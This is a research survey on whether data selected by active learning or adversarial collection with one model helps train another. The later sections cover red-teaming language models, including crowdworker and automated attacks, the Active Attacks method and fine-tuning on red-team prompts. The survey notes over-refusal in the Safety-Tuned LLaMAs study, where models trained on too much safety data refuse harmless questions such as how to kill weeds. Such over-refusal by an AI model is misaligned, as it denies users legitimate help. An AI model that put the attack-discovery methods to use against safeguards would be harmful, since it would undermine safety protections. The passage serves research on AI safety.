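Van Tulder and Loog also asked which pairs of models could guarantee reusability on every possible problem. They found two necessary conditions. The acquisition model must be able to represent every classifier that the successor can, because otherwise nobody collected the evidence needed to judge the successor's additional classifiers. The successor must also be able to represent the acquisition model's best classifier. If it can't, the choice is among the remaining classifiers, and the data may contain plenty of evidence that the best classifier beats them but little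 evidence for ranking them.

Together, the conditions require an acquisition model at least as flexible as the successor, and a problem where extra flexibility doesn't help. Even then, they only ensure that both models reach the same classifier given unlimited data. To guarantee reuse with limited data, van Tulder and Loog add that the successor should also be able to represent the intermediate classifiers. Two models that meet all these conditions are nearly the same.

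The first condition rules out selecting data with a small model and then training a more flexible one on it. This is the condition that fails in the four-cluster case.

However, reuse could still work most of the time without a guarantee for every possible problem. Van Tulder and Loog suggest looking instead for probabilistic bounds, which would limit how much worse the reused data are likely to be than randomly sampled data. They expect such bounds to need strong assumptions about the data.

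### Measuring the distance between two datasets

A well-known bound from research on domain adaptation (training on data from one source for use on another) gives a more graded answer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $f$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$ with two possible outputs. Write $\varepsilon_S(f)$ for its error on the source, here the selected data without weights, and $\varepsilon_T(f)$ for its error on the target, the population where people will use it. Then

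$$\varepsilon_T(f) \le \varepsilon_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error on source and target that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, and training on the source is unlikely to help. The distance in the middle is

$$d(S,T) = 2\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_S[f(x)\ne f'(x)] - \Pr_T[f(x)\ne f'(x)]\Big|.$$

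The distance is based on how often two classifiers in the class disagree with each other. The pair whose disagreement rate differs most between the source and the target determines the distance. Differences between the datasets that do not change any pair's disagreement rate have no effect on it.

The distance therefore depends on the successor. Suppose half of all messages contain weapon words, both in the population and in the selected data. In the population, 10% of each half is in slang, but in the selected data only 1% is. Suppose also that weapon words are compliments in slang and harmful requests use other words, so the correct label is reversed. Classifiers that look only for weapon words cannot tell slang from standard language. Any two of them disagree on all messages, on none, or on one of the halves. Each of these groups makes up the same share of the population as of the selected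 data, so the distance is zero. A successor that also recognises slang could produce two classifiers that differ only on slang messages. They would disagree on 10% of the population and 1% of the selected data, so half the distance would be 9 percentage points.

The simple model's advantage is smaller than it appears. It mislabels all the slang, which makes up 1% of the source and 10% of the target, so its $\lambda$ is 11 points. The flexible successor has a $\lambda$ of zero because it could in principle label everything correctly. But if it learns the weapon-word rule from the few slang examples it sees, its error will be 1% on the source and 10% on the target. The bound gives $1+9+0=10$, which equals the actual target error. More capable successors can gain more from the right data, but they also have more ways to go wrong on data collected for a simpler model.

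The distance requires no labels, so a developer can estimate it before paying for any. Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler version can be computed by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does well, the datasets are far apart. The result is only an upper bound, so a large distance does not prove that reuse will fail, and it covers only two-way classification, such as marking requests as harmful or harmless. *Domain Adaptation*, which builds on an earlier version of the work, extends the distance to other measures of loss.

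### Why neural networks may do better without the correction

Most applications choose from a fixed pool and do not put an example back after labelling it. This breaks the simple weighting formula, because the pool changes with every choice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this setting. Let $N$ be the size of the pool, $M$ the number of labels in total, and $q_m$ the probability with which the learner picked its $m$-th example from those remaining. Under random selection, that probability would have been $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The example's weight is

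$$v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)\,u_m/q_m}{N-m}.$$

If the learner picks at random, $q_m$ equals $u_m$ and every weight is 1. Suppose it wants 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000. A first pick with a tenth of the chance it would have under random selection gets a weight of about 9.1, and one with ten times that chance gets about 0.19. This estimator, called LURE, builds on a simpler one called PURE. PURE is also unbiased, but it weights early picks more than late ones even under random selection, from 1.10 for the first label to 0.90 for the last in this example.

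A rule that always takes the highest-scoring example has no useful $q_m$, but the learner can easily fix this by picking at random in a small fraction of cases and following the rule in the rest. A small fraction satisfies the theory but may be too small in practice. In the four-cluster case, using 100 of the 1,000 labels for random picks would give each outer cluster a selection probability of about 0.01, the same setting that missed a given cluster in 37% of runs. Reducing that miss rate to below 5% would take about 300 random labels.

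Farquhar and colleagues found that the corrected weights brought linear regression close to the best achievable loss with only a few labels. With a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified small images, the weights removed the bias, and on the main dataset, a modified set of handwritten digits, the loss estimates varied no more than before. But networks trained with the weights did about as well as networks trained without them, or slightly worse.

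Their explanation is that two errors had been cancelling each other out. A network overfits, matching its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the loss on the selected data too high. For linear regression, the overfitting was small, and removing the selection bias helped. For the network on handwritten digits, the two errors were similar in size, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting with nothing to offset it. On a second image dataset, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, and correcting the bias made comparatively little difference.

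Weights are also likely to have little effect in large models, for a simpler reason. They matter when a model can reduce its error on some examples only by accepting more error on others. A network with enough capacity can fit every labelled example, which brings every term in the weighted sum close to zero whatever its weight. Farquhar and colleagues note that Byrd and Lipton had already questioned the value of importance weighting in deep learning in 2019. Language models are vastly larger than the network in these experiments, and developers often fine-tune them only briefly, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size. The experiments also trained the same type of model that had selected the data, so they don't show whether the cancellation would be similar for a different successor.

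Weights are more clearly useful for testing than for training. A finished model does not learn from the test examples, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset. If a team picks test prompts with known probabilities and favors those most likely to cause failures, the weighted failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole pool. If the selection rule is good at finding failures, the estimate can also be more precise than one from random prompts.

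### Red-teaming without known odds

Red-teaming data rarely come with anything that could serve as $s(x)$. Nobody knows how likely a crowdworker was to think of a particular trick. If a language model writes the attacks, the probability of each prompt can be calculated, but training keeps changing the model, and collectors then remove duplicates and filter by the judge's verdict. Anyone with only the finished dataset would have to estimate the weights by comparing the dataset's density with the population's, a method that van Tulder and Loog describe as variable and unreliable.

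It is also unclear which population the weights should match. In the first example, weighting made 200 disguised messages count for only their 10% share of ordinary traffic. But a safety team may have oversampled disguised messages on purpose, because one successful attack could be serious and attackers will use whatever works. Weighting the data to match ordinary traffic would then partly undo that choice.

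Knowing the exact odds would not fix the invented dataset of story and slang prompts from the previous section, where the successor needed training on slang. Weighting each slang prompt 2,980 times as heavily as a story prompt would balance the weighted totals over many such datasets. But most of these datasets would contain no slang prompts, and most of the others would contain exactly one, which would have to provide all of the successor's training against slang.

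Slang prompts in that example had some chance of selection, but many real collection procedures exclude whole kinds of prompt. If the collector keeps only attacks that worked, every prompt that the acquisition model reliably resists has a selection probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues show that when some examples have no chance of selection, their estimators underestimate the loss by exactly the amount those examples would have contributed. If the excluded prompts make up 5% of the population and the successor fails on all of them, its estimated failure rate will be 5 points too low, however carefully the rest are weighted. *Active Learning with Logged Data* considers a milder version of the problem, in which the old selection policy is known but covered some essential regions poorly, and proposes combining the existing data with a small number of newly labelled examples.

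## Experiments that trained one model on data selected with another

Theory doesn't settle whether a particular successor will benefit from reused data, so several research groups have trained successors on such data and measured the result. Most of these experiments predate today's language models and concern tasks other than safety, such as telling opinions from facts or finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. People agree fairly well on the correct answers in these tasks, so it is easier to trace a bad result to the choice of examples rather than to the labels.

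### Every pairing of three classifiers

Lowell and colleagues used three text classifiers: a support vector machine, a convolutional network (CNN), which responds to short patterns of words, and an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time. Each classifier selected training data, and the team trained all three on each selection. The team reserved a fifth of each of four datasets for testing and treated the rest as an unlabelled pool. Every model started from the same random 2.5% of the pool. Scores are averages over ten runs with different starting samples.

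On Subjectivity, a dataset of 10,000 statements that are either objective or subjective, the LSTM reached these accuracies after training on 10% of the pool:

| Source of the LSTM's training data | Uncertainty sampling | Query by committee |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Selected with the support vector machine | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Selected with the CNN | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Selected with the LSTM itself | 84.1% | 84.8% |

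With uncertainty sampling, the LSTM gained 1.2 points from its own selection and nothing from the other two models' selections. With query by committee, it gained from all three. Reusability between the same two models can therefore depend on the selection rule. A difference of 0.2 points could be noise even over ten runs, so the count over all comparisons is better evidence than any single row.

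The study's tables contain 128 classification results in which the successor differed from the acquisition model. Active learning beat random sampling in 48 of them (37.5%), compared with 60.9% of cases in which a model trained on its own selection. Changing the model made success less likely, but it cannot explain all the failures, because active learning often failed even when the model stayed the same.

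Transfers beat random sampling in 19 of 32 cases on the Subjectivity dataset, but in only 8 of 32 on TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six subjects. The results also depended on the successor model. The LSTM gained from other models' selections in 9 of 40 cases, and the CNN in 19 of 40.

Most of the losses were small, but a few were not. On a dataset of customer reviews, a committee of LSTMs selected a fifth of the pool. The CNN scored 65.2% when trained on this selection and 74.1% when trained on random data, and the support vector machine lost almost as much. The LSTM also lost 2.6 points. It was the weakest of the three classifiers on these reviews, so its committee's disagreements may have been a poor guide to which reviews were worth labelling.

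Models sometimes did best when trained on data that another model had selected. With a fifth of the TREC pool, the CNN scored 76.1% when trained on random data, 77.3% on its own selection and 78.0% on the LSTM's. Tomanek and Morik had found the same with older models.

The study also covered named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. A conditional random field, an older statistical method, and a neural network were each trained on data selected with the other. Of 16 such transfers, 15 beat random sampling and one tied with it. On the larger dataset, with 10% of the pool, the conditional random field scored 73.8 when trained on randomly sampled data, 75.5 on its own selection and 75.4 on the neural network's.

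Lowell and colleagues note that earlier work also found good transfer on this task, but they don't explain it. One likely reason is that most words in ordinary text are not names, so a random sentence may contain little to learn from. Almost any tagger will be least sure about sentences with unusual names, so two quite different models can agree on which sentences are worth labelling. In sentiment or topic classification, every text carries a label, and models may disagree more about which texts are hard.

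The team also checked whether borrowed data changed what the neural classifiers learned. For each test text, they ranked all the others by their similarity to it in the network's internal representation. The rankings from networks trained on borrowed data and those trained on their own selections had average correlations of at least 0.956. The networks represented the texts in nearly the same way but still differed in accuracy, which suggests that borrowed data did harm mostly by shifting the boundary between classes.

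Results like these are sensitive to details of the training set-up. The team's numbers at first differed considerably from those of a similar earlier study, and the team traced much of the discrepancy to the pretrained word vectors that the networks started from.

### Transfers between pretrained models

Those classifiers had learned little about language before they saw the task. Jelenić and colleagues ran a similar test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models already trained on large bodies of text. They combined the models with four datasets and three selection rules: entropy sampling, BADGE and core-set, which picks examples that are spread out in the model's internal representation. This gave 72 transfers between models and 36 cases in which a model trained on data it had selected itself. The team ran each from 20 starting samples.

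The team scored each selection by the area under its learning curve, compared with the same area for random sampling. A selection that started badly and then recovered could still score below random sampling, so the team also computed the area without the first 500 labels.

| | Better than random | No significant difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 transfers, whole curve | 40 | 15 | 17 |
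| 72 transfers, after the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |
| 36 cases without a change of model, whole curve | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 36 cases without a change of model, after the first 500 labels | 33 | 2 | 1 |

Over the whole learning curve, 24% of the transfers did worse than random sampling, compared with 6% of the cases where the model stayed the same. After the first 500 labels, the share of transfers that did worse fell to 7%. A developer who inherits a finished dataset trains on all of it, so the 7% figure is usually the relevant one. The 24% figure matters if the labelling stopped early.

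Both studies used TREC, and in both, transfers compared better with random sampling once more questions were labelled. In Lowell and colleagues' study, none of the 16 TREC transfers beat random sampling with 10% of the pool labelled (about 480 questions), but half did at 20% (about 950). In Jelenić and colleagues' study, 8 of 18 TREC transfers did worse than random sampling over the whole curve. Over the part of the curve after the first 500 labels, none did worse and 16 did better.

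Nine of the 17 bad transfers had ELECTRA as the successor. Entropy sampling accounted for 11 of the 17, core-set for 4 and BADGE for 2.

### Measuring whether two models select alike

To explain these differences, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models select. They ran active learning once with the acquisition model $A$ and once with the successor $S$, and compared the batches round by round. Their measure, acquisition sequence mismatch, is

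$$\text{mismatch}(A,S)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|B_t|}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{|B_t|} d\big(x^{A}_{t,i},\,x^{S}_{t,\pi(i)}\big).$$

$T$ is the number of rounds and $|B_t|$ the number of examples in round $t$. The distance $d$ compares the average word vectors of two texts, using word vectors that belong to neither model. The pairing $\pi$ matches each example in one batch with one in the other to minimize the total distance. Two models that pick different texts with similar content therefore get a low mismatch.

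Suppose each model selects a batch of two examples. The acquisition model selects a request in slang and a request framed as a story, and the successor selects another request in slang and a medical question. If, to use invented numbers, the distance is 0.1 between the two slang requests and 0.5 between the story and the medical question, the average is 0.3. The formula uses this pairing because the other would give larger distances.

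In all four datasets, transfers with a lower mismatch tended to go better, but the rank correlations were weak: −0.11 on Subjectivity, −0.19 on CoLA (a test of grammaticality), −0.27 on AG News (news topics) and −0.38 on TREC. Even on TREC, mismatch accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in how the transfers ranked (0.38² ≈ 0.14). Mismatch is also of little use for deciding whether to reuse a dataset, because computing it requires a full round of active learning with the successor, which would already produce data selected for that model.

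The mismatch measure is more useful for understanding why BADGE transferred better than entropy sampling. The selection rule had a significant effect on mismatch, but the model pair did not, and BADGE had the lowest mismatch of the three rules. But when the researchers compared the complete datasets instead of the successive batches, entropy sampling produced the most similar ones. With entropy sampling, different models selected much the same examples in a different order.

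The researchers speculate that BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have roughly the same decision boundary. BADGE would cover all of it in every round, so the three models would pick similar batches from the start. With entropy sampling, they would start on different stretches of the boundary but cover the rest in later rounds. This fits the transfer results, in which the difference between BADGE and entropy sampling had disappeared by the last round.

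Core-set had the highest mismatch of the three, probably because it relies on a model's internal representation, which differs more between models than the boundary does. Yet only 4 of its 24 transfers did worse than random sampling. Different models can evidently select different data that are all reasonably useful, so reuse does not require a low mismatch.

### Small models that select for large ones

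Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, used small models to select training data for large ones. The small models were distilled, meaning that they were trained to imitate the output probabilities of a larger model, as DistilBERT imitates BERT.

BERT did as well when trained on data selected by DistilBERT as when trained on its own selection, but ELECTRA did clearly worse with DistilBERT's selection than with its own. Model size was not the cause, because ELECTRA's performance dropped by a similar amount when the full BERT model selected the data, as did BERT's when ELECTRA selected it. These drops are relative to training on the model's own selection, so data selected by another model may still be no worse than a random sample.

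To see why the distilled models worked, the team trained each model on 1% of AG News and compared the models' uncertainty about the remaining texts. In nearly every case, a model's uncertainty correlated best with that of its own teacher or student. Van Tulder and Loog's guarantee requires the acquisition model to be at least as flexible as the successor, and DistilBERT is presumably less flexible than BERT. In practice, the small model's flexibility seems to have mattered less than whether it was unsure about the same texts as the large one.

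Tsvigun and colleagues propose a way to avoid the performance drop when the successor comes from another model family. DistilBERT selects the examples that people label, and BERT trains on those labels. BERT then labels the rest of the pool, a filter removes the labels that look wrong, and the successor trains on the human and automatic labels together. With ELECTRA as the successor on a named-entity dataset, this removed the drop completely, although ELECTRA was generally the better model on that dataset. Results were worse when the automatic labelling was done by DistilBERT or by ELECTRA, which had to start from the unsuitable selection.

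Adding automatic labels restores much of what selection removed, because the successor now sees most of the pool in roughly its original proportions. But the added labels are only as good as the model that produced them. If the human labels include no examples from some group, the labelling model may confidently mislabel the entire group, and a filter based on confidence would let the errors through. Tsvigun and colleagues warn that a labelling model much weaker than the successor can make results worse, and they recommend comparing results with and without automatic labels on held-out data.

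Two newer studies with large language models come close to these experiments. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model learns from pairs that contrast alternative actions in simulated household tasks. The researchers collected the pairs with Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged to train the smaller Qwen3-4B. In unfamiliar settings, Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 83.6% when trained only to imitate expert behaviour. Training on the pairs before imitation raised it to 91.0%. Adding reinforcement learning to both versions reduced the gain from 7.5 points to 3.0. The experiment didn't include pairs collected with Qwen3-4B or a random baseline, so it can't show whether the change of model made the pairs less useful.

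The other study, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), uses small models to select test items for larger ones and corrects the results with the LURE weights. The estimates were generally more accurate than those from random test items. In one exception, Llama 2 70B selected items poorly even though it was also the model under test. The researchers traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. A rule that selects likely errors will also select mislabelled items, however closely the two models match.

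### Questions written to defeat a model

In other experiments, which are closer to red-teaming, people write new examples to make a model fail. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, asked crowdworkers to write questions about short passages, which a model then answered. If the model's answer shared enough words with the correct one, the worker had to try again, so only questions the model got wrong entered the dataset.

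The team collected three datasets in this way, each against a stronger model than the last. The first model was BiDAF, an older network, followed by BERT and RoBERTa. On ordinary questions from SQuAD, a large public dataset, the models scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 respectively. Unless noted, scores from this study measure how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa in 44.0%.

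Each dataset had 10,000 training questions. As a baseline, the team took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about passages from the same set. They then trained all three models on all four datasets, ten times each. RoBERTa's results were as follows:

| RoBERTa's training questions | Ordinary SQuAD test | Test written against BiDAF | Test written against BERT | Test written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
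| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The last column measures how well RoBERTa performs where it is weak. Training on questions written against RoBERTa raised the score by 18.9 points over ordinary training. Questions written against BiDAF, a far weaker model, raised it by 17.8 points, or 94% as much. The BiDAF questions also gave RoBERTa its best results on the tests written against BiDAF and BERT. BERT's best score on the test written against RoBERTa came from training on the BiDAF questions.

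These results suggest that later models can still learn nearly as much from data collected against an obsolete model as from new data. But the first column shows that RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions after training on such data, and the loss grew with the strength of the acquisition model. Compared with ordinary training, it lost 2.8 points when the training questions were written against BiDAF, 7.7 when they were written against BERT and 10.7 when they were written against RoBERTa itself. By Tomanek's definition, the questions written against BiDAF are reusable by RoBERTa if the test consists of hard questions, but not if it consists of ordinary ones.

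Workers move further from ordinary questions when they write against stronger models. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, 57 had an answer that appeared almost word for word in the passage, compared with 8 in a sample of questions written against BiDAF. Some useful kinds of question also nearly disappeared once the model could handle them. Questions that required a comparison made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, 1% of the one against BERT and 3% of the one against RoBERTa. This probably explains why RoBERTa scored higher on DROP, a separate dataset with many comparison questions, after training on the questions written against BiDAF (55.4) than after training on those written against RoBERTa itself (51.2).

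Errors in the data may also explain part of the loss. The team asked three more people to answer each test question and called it answerable if at least one of them gave the expected answer. By this standard, 88% of the questions written against BiDAF were answerable, compared with only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The team removed unanswerable questions from the validation and test sets. For the training data, they dropped only the workers with very poor records, so the training questions written against RoBERTa may well have contained more mistakes.

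BiDAF itself did worse after training on questions written against it than after training on ordinary questions. It scored 11.6 rather than 15.7 on the matching test, and 20.9 rather than 54.3 on ordinary SQuAD. Data aimed at a model's weaknesses don't help if the model lacks the capacity to correct them, and a stronger successor may benefit more from such data than the original model.

Some of the weaknesses were also specific to a single training run. The team retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and the new copy gave exactly the right answer to 18.9% of the test questions that the original had got wrong. A dataset of questions that one copy of a model got wrong therefore includes some that another copy would have answered correctly.

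### Keeping only the successful attempts

The crowdworkers in *Beat the AI* knew they had to fool a model, and this alone may have changed how they wrote. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated this effect from the effect of actually fooling the model. They randomly assigned workers to three groups, all of which wrote questions about the same passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present.

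The researchers built three datasets with the same number of questions for each passage, about 11,300 in total. The first contained questions from the BERT group that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions that group had written for the same passages. The third contained questions from the group without a model.

After training on questions that had fooled a different model, BERT, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions exactly right on a test that Bartolo and colleagues had built against RoBERTa. After training on ordinary questions, it answered 12.8%. But ordinary questions gave the better result on 11 of 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, often by a wide margin, such as 66.4% against 60.0% on SQuAD and 47.0% against 37.0% on a set of trivia questions. The exception was DROP, whose makers had also written questions against a model.

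RoBERTa was more accurate on all 12 of these outside tests when trained on the random sample from the BERT group than when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT. The two datasets gave similar results on the three adversarial tests from *Beat the AI*, so leaving out the questions that BERT had answered correctly did not help even on hard questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the workers' attempts to fool the model explain their results better than whether those attempts succeeded.

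The types of question suggest how this happened. In the validation set of ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", and the random draw from the same workers' questions fell in between. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, and workers who noticed this had a financial reason to ask about something else. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then removed most of the remaining questions about dates.

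### Twenty rounds instead of one

That study ran a single round against fixed models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that the paragraph either supported or did not support. One group worked without a model, another against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third against a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and about 7,000 of them passed a check by other workers.

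The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. For the first four rounds, RoBERTa did best when trained on the ordinary data. Progress with these data then levelled off, and by round 20 RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors with data from the group with the retrained model than with the ordinary data. Data from the group with the fixed model gave results in between. The fixed model stayed about as easy to fool as at the start, so workers could keep using the same tricks, while the retrained model became steadily harder to fool.

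To find out whether the data were too specific to RoBERTa, Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a newer model, on all three datasets.

| ALBERT's training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the new data | 69.1% |
| Written without a model | 83.1% |
| Written against the fixed RoBERTa | 84.6% |
| Written against the retrained RoBERTa | 85.8% |

ALBERT also did best with the data from the retrained model, but it made 16% fewer errors than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Some of the benefit was therefore specific to RoBERTa. Switching from the fixed model's data to the retrained model's also helped ALBERT less than it helped RoBERTa.

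None of the three datasets improved RoBERTa's scores on HANS and MNLI, two public test sets of statements about other texts. It scored about the same whichever dataset it had trained on.

### Why the results differ

Bartolo and colleagues found that data collected against a model was widely useful, Kaushik and colleagues found that such data was harmful on most outside tests, and Wallace and colleagues found that it was harmful at first and better later. The studies used different successors and tasks, but most of their disagreement comes from how many examples covered each kind of input, what else the successor trained on, and how strong the acquisition model was.

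Kaushik and colleagues spread about 11,300 questions over about 3,400 passages, or around three per passage, so the kinds of question that workers avoided were scarce or missing. Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 examples per paragraph. Even a neglected kind of statement had probably turned up several times by then, and the difficult ones added something new. The active-learning experiments also suggest that having more examples helps, since most of the bad transfers between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA disappeared once the first 500 labels no longer counted. Van Tulder and Loog saw the same with their neglected clusters.

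Adding other training data can also make up for what a selected dataset lacks. When Bartolo and colleagues added all 87,599 SQuAD training questions to each adversarial dataset, the models no longer did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions. RoBERTa scored 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone and between 86.5 and 86.7 when trained on SQuAD plus any of the three adversarial datasets. On the test questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 45.9 with the training questions written against RoBERTa and 42.4 with those written against BiDAF, a clearer lead than without the SQuAD data. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on very hard questions overfits to them, and that ordinary questions prevent this.

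The protection seems to extend only to the kind of data that was added. Kaushik and colleagues also mixed their questions with 23,100 ordinary ones from another source. RoBERTa trained on the mixture with BERT-fooling questions answered 72.6% of questions from that source exactly right, compared with 73.0% when ordinary questions took their place. The BERT-fooling questions still gave worse results on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. Including the failed attempts made most of these gaps much smaller. Mixing may also explain why *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which collected data against models over three rounds, reported record results on existing benchmarks. According to Kaushik and colleagues, its improvement on the original test set came from training on a mixture of original and adversarial data.

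The strength of the acquisition model explains much of the remaining difference between the two question-answering studies. Bartolo and colleagues tested their models on Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to defeat a model. BERT scored 68.2 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions, 69.8 after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 65.7 and 62.4 after training on those written against BERT and RoBERTa, respectively. Kaushik and colleagues used only BERT and ELECTRA as acquisition models, both stronger than BiDAF. A weak model still fails on many fairly ordinary questions, so a dataset of its failures includes them. A strong model fails less often and on more unusual questions, so a successor trained only on those failures gets little practice with the questions people usually ask.

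## Red-team prompts used to train other language models

A model can pass a safety test for the wrong reasons more easily than a question-answering test. A new model can pass by refusing everything, or because the test consists of attacks that were found on a different model and might never have worked on the new one. Both problems make it hard to tell how much reused red-team prompts have helped new models.

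### The Anthropic attacks of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues were early to use attacks on one model to help train others. They had 324 crowdworkers attack 12 models built by the AI company Anthropic, which released all 38,961 attacks. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single model with 52 billion parameters, whose only safety measure was a prompt with 14 example conversations. The team concentrated on this model because they wanted training data.

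The team used the crowdworkers' choices of the more harmful reply to train preference models, which score how harmless a response is. These models had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The team then used them to build two kinds of language model. The first uses rejection sampling, in which a prompted model writes 16 responses and the preference model picks the least harmful. The second is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

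The crowdworkers attacked these successors with new prompts. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling. The 14 example conversations alone made no clear difference. So data from attacks on one large model helped protect other models, some of them much smaller, against attacks that people wrote later.

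The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of changing models. The team didn't attack the successors to collect a comparable training set, so the borrowed data has no baseline. The preference models had also learned from other data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the training, lists 44,000 comparisons from red-teaming and 96,000 from conversations in which workers chose the more helpful reply. All but 2,000 of the red-teaming comparisons came from a version of the original prompted model. A later batch of 22,000 comparisons, from conversations with RLHF models, included no red-teaming.

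The preference model's scores are also open to doubt, because RLHF had trained the models to get high scores from it. The evidence that larger RLHF models were safer came from these scores, while the crowdworkers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, but Ganguli and colleagues believe this may be because its responses tended to be evasive.

The attacks are less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, and some workers repeatedly used the same template, which pays well when people earn by the task. The main results held up when Anthropic's researchers controlled for these prolific workers, but a later model trained on the data still learns mostly from their ideas. No attack asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers also knew of a type of attack that worked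 on the RLHF model but was missing from the released data.

Other researchers soon used the prompts to train models unrelated to Anthropic's. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 questions at random from the dataset. They used GPT-3.5 to rephrase the questions as instructions and to write new, safe responses, because the original replies often lacked a reasonable refusal. They then fine-tuned two LLaMA models and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 of these items. A few hundred items made the models substantially safer with no significant loss of general ability, and the results were very similar for all three. With too many items, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

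A random draw from the dataset probably included many failed attacks, since the crowdworkers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful. This may have helped, because Kaushik and colleagues found that question-answering data worked better when they kept the attempts that had failed to fool the model. But Bianchi and colleagues compared their models with models that had no added safety data, so their result can't show whether attacks on Anthropic's models were better training material than other harmful requests.

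In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used one Llama model to select fine-tuning data that tends to weaken safety. They found that the same data also weakened the safety of other models, including one from a different family.

### Attack, fine-tune, start again

Yun and colleagues tested reuse more directly. They collected prompts by attacking one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and used them to train nine others.

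The Active Attacks method begins like ordinary automated red-teaming, and the researchers save prompts that the judge scores above a threshold in a dataset. After 1,000 training steps, the acquisition model, instructed to refuse, writes a refusal for each saved prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the prompt-refusal pairs. They then replace the attacker with a fresh copy and clear its store of past prompts, so that its behavior from the previous round does not carry over. A full run takes 5,000 steps and includes four of these updates.

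The dataset keeps the prompts from every round. At the end, the researchers train an attacker to imitate all of them and draw 1,024 prompts from it. The periodic fine-tuning adds only about 6% to the training time.

An invented example shows how the updates can broaden a dataset. Suppose that three kinds of attack are equally common under the reference model, and that the judge gives them average scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 on the original acquisition model. Each kind's share is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for automated red-teaming, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is again 0.1. Suppose that after each round, fine-tuning lowers the score of the most common kind to 0.05 and does not change the others.

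| Kind of attack (invented) | Score on the original model | Share if the model never changes | Share over three equal rounds with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 86.7% | 29.1% |
| Second | 0.75 | 11.7% | 33.5% |
| Third | 0.55 | 1.6% | 37.4% |

In a dataset of 1,024 prompts, the number of attacks of the third kind rises from about 16 to 383. A successor that already refuses the first two kinds but not the third could learn far more from the second dataset. In real fine-tuning, however, learning to refuse one kind of attack may also lower the scores of the others, and the attacker might then never find them.

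The main comparison was with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which trains the attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward instead of repeating the best one. Lee and colleagues had already used GFlowNets for red-teaming, and Active Attacks adds the updates to their method. After fine-tuning on GFlowNet prompts, Qwen2.5 1.5B resisted 99.8% of GFlowNet attacks but only 68.7% of those from Active Attacks. After fine-tuning on the broader set of Active Attacks prompts, it resisted more than 99% of both.

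In their abstract, Yun and colleagues express this as a relative gain of more than 400 times, which is the ratio of the 31.28% of attacks that got through in one direction to the 0.07% in the other. This ratio is unstable because the smaller number is so close to zero. The same calculation gives about 120 for a Mistral model and 40 for Gemma 3 4B, although a similar share of Active Attacks prompts got through on all three models.

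### Nine successors

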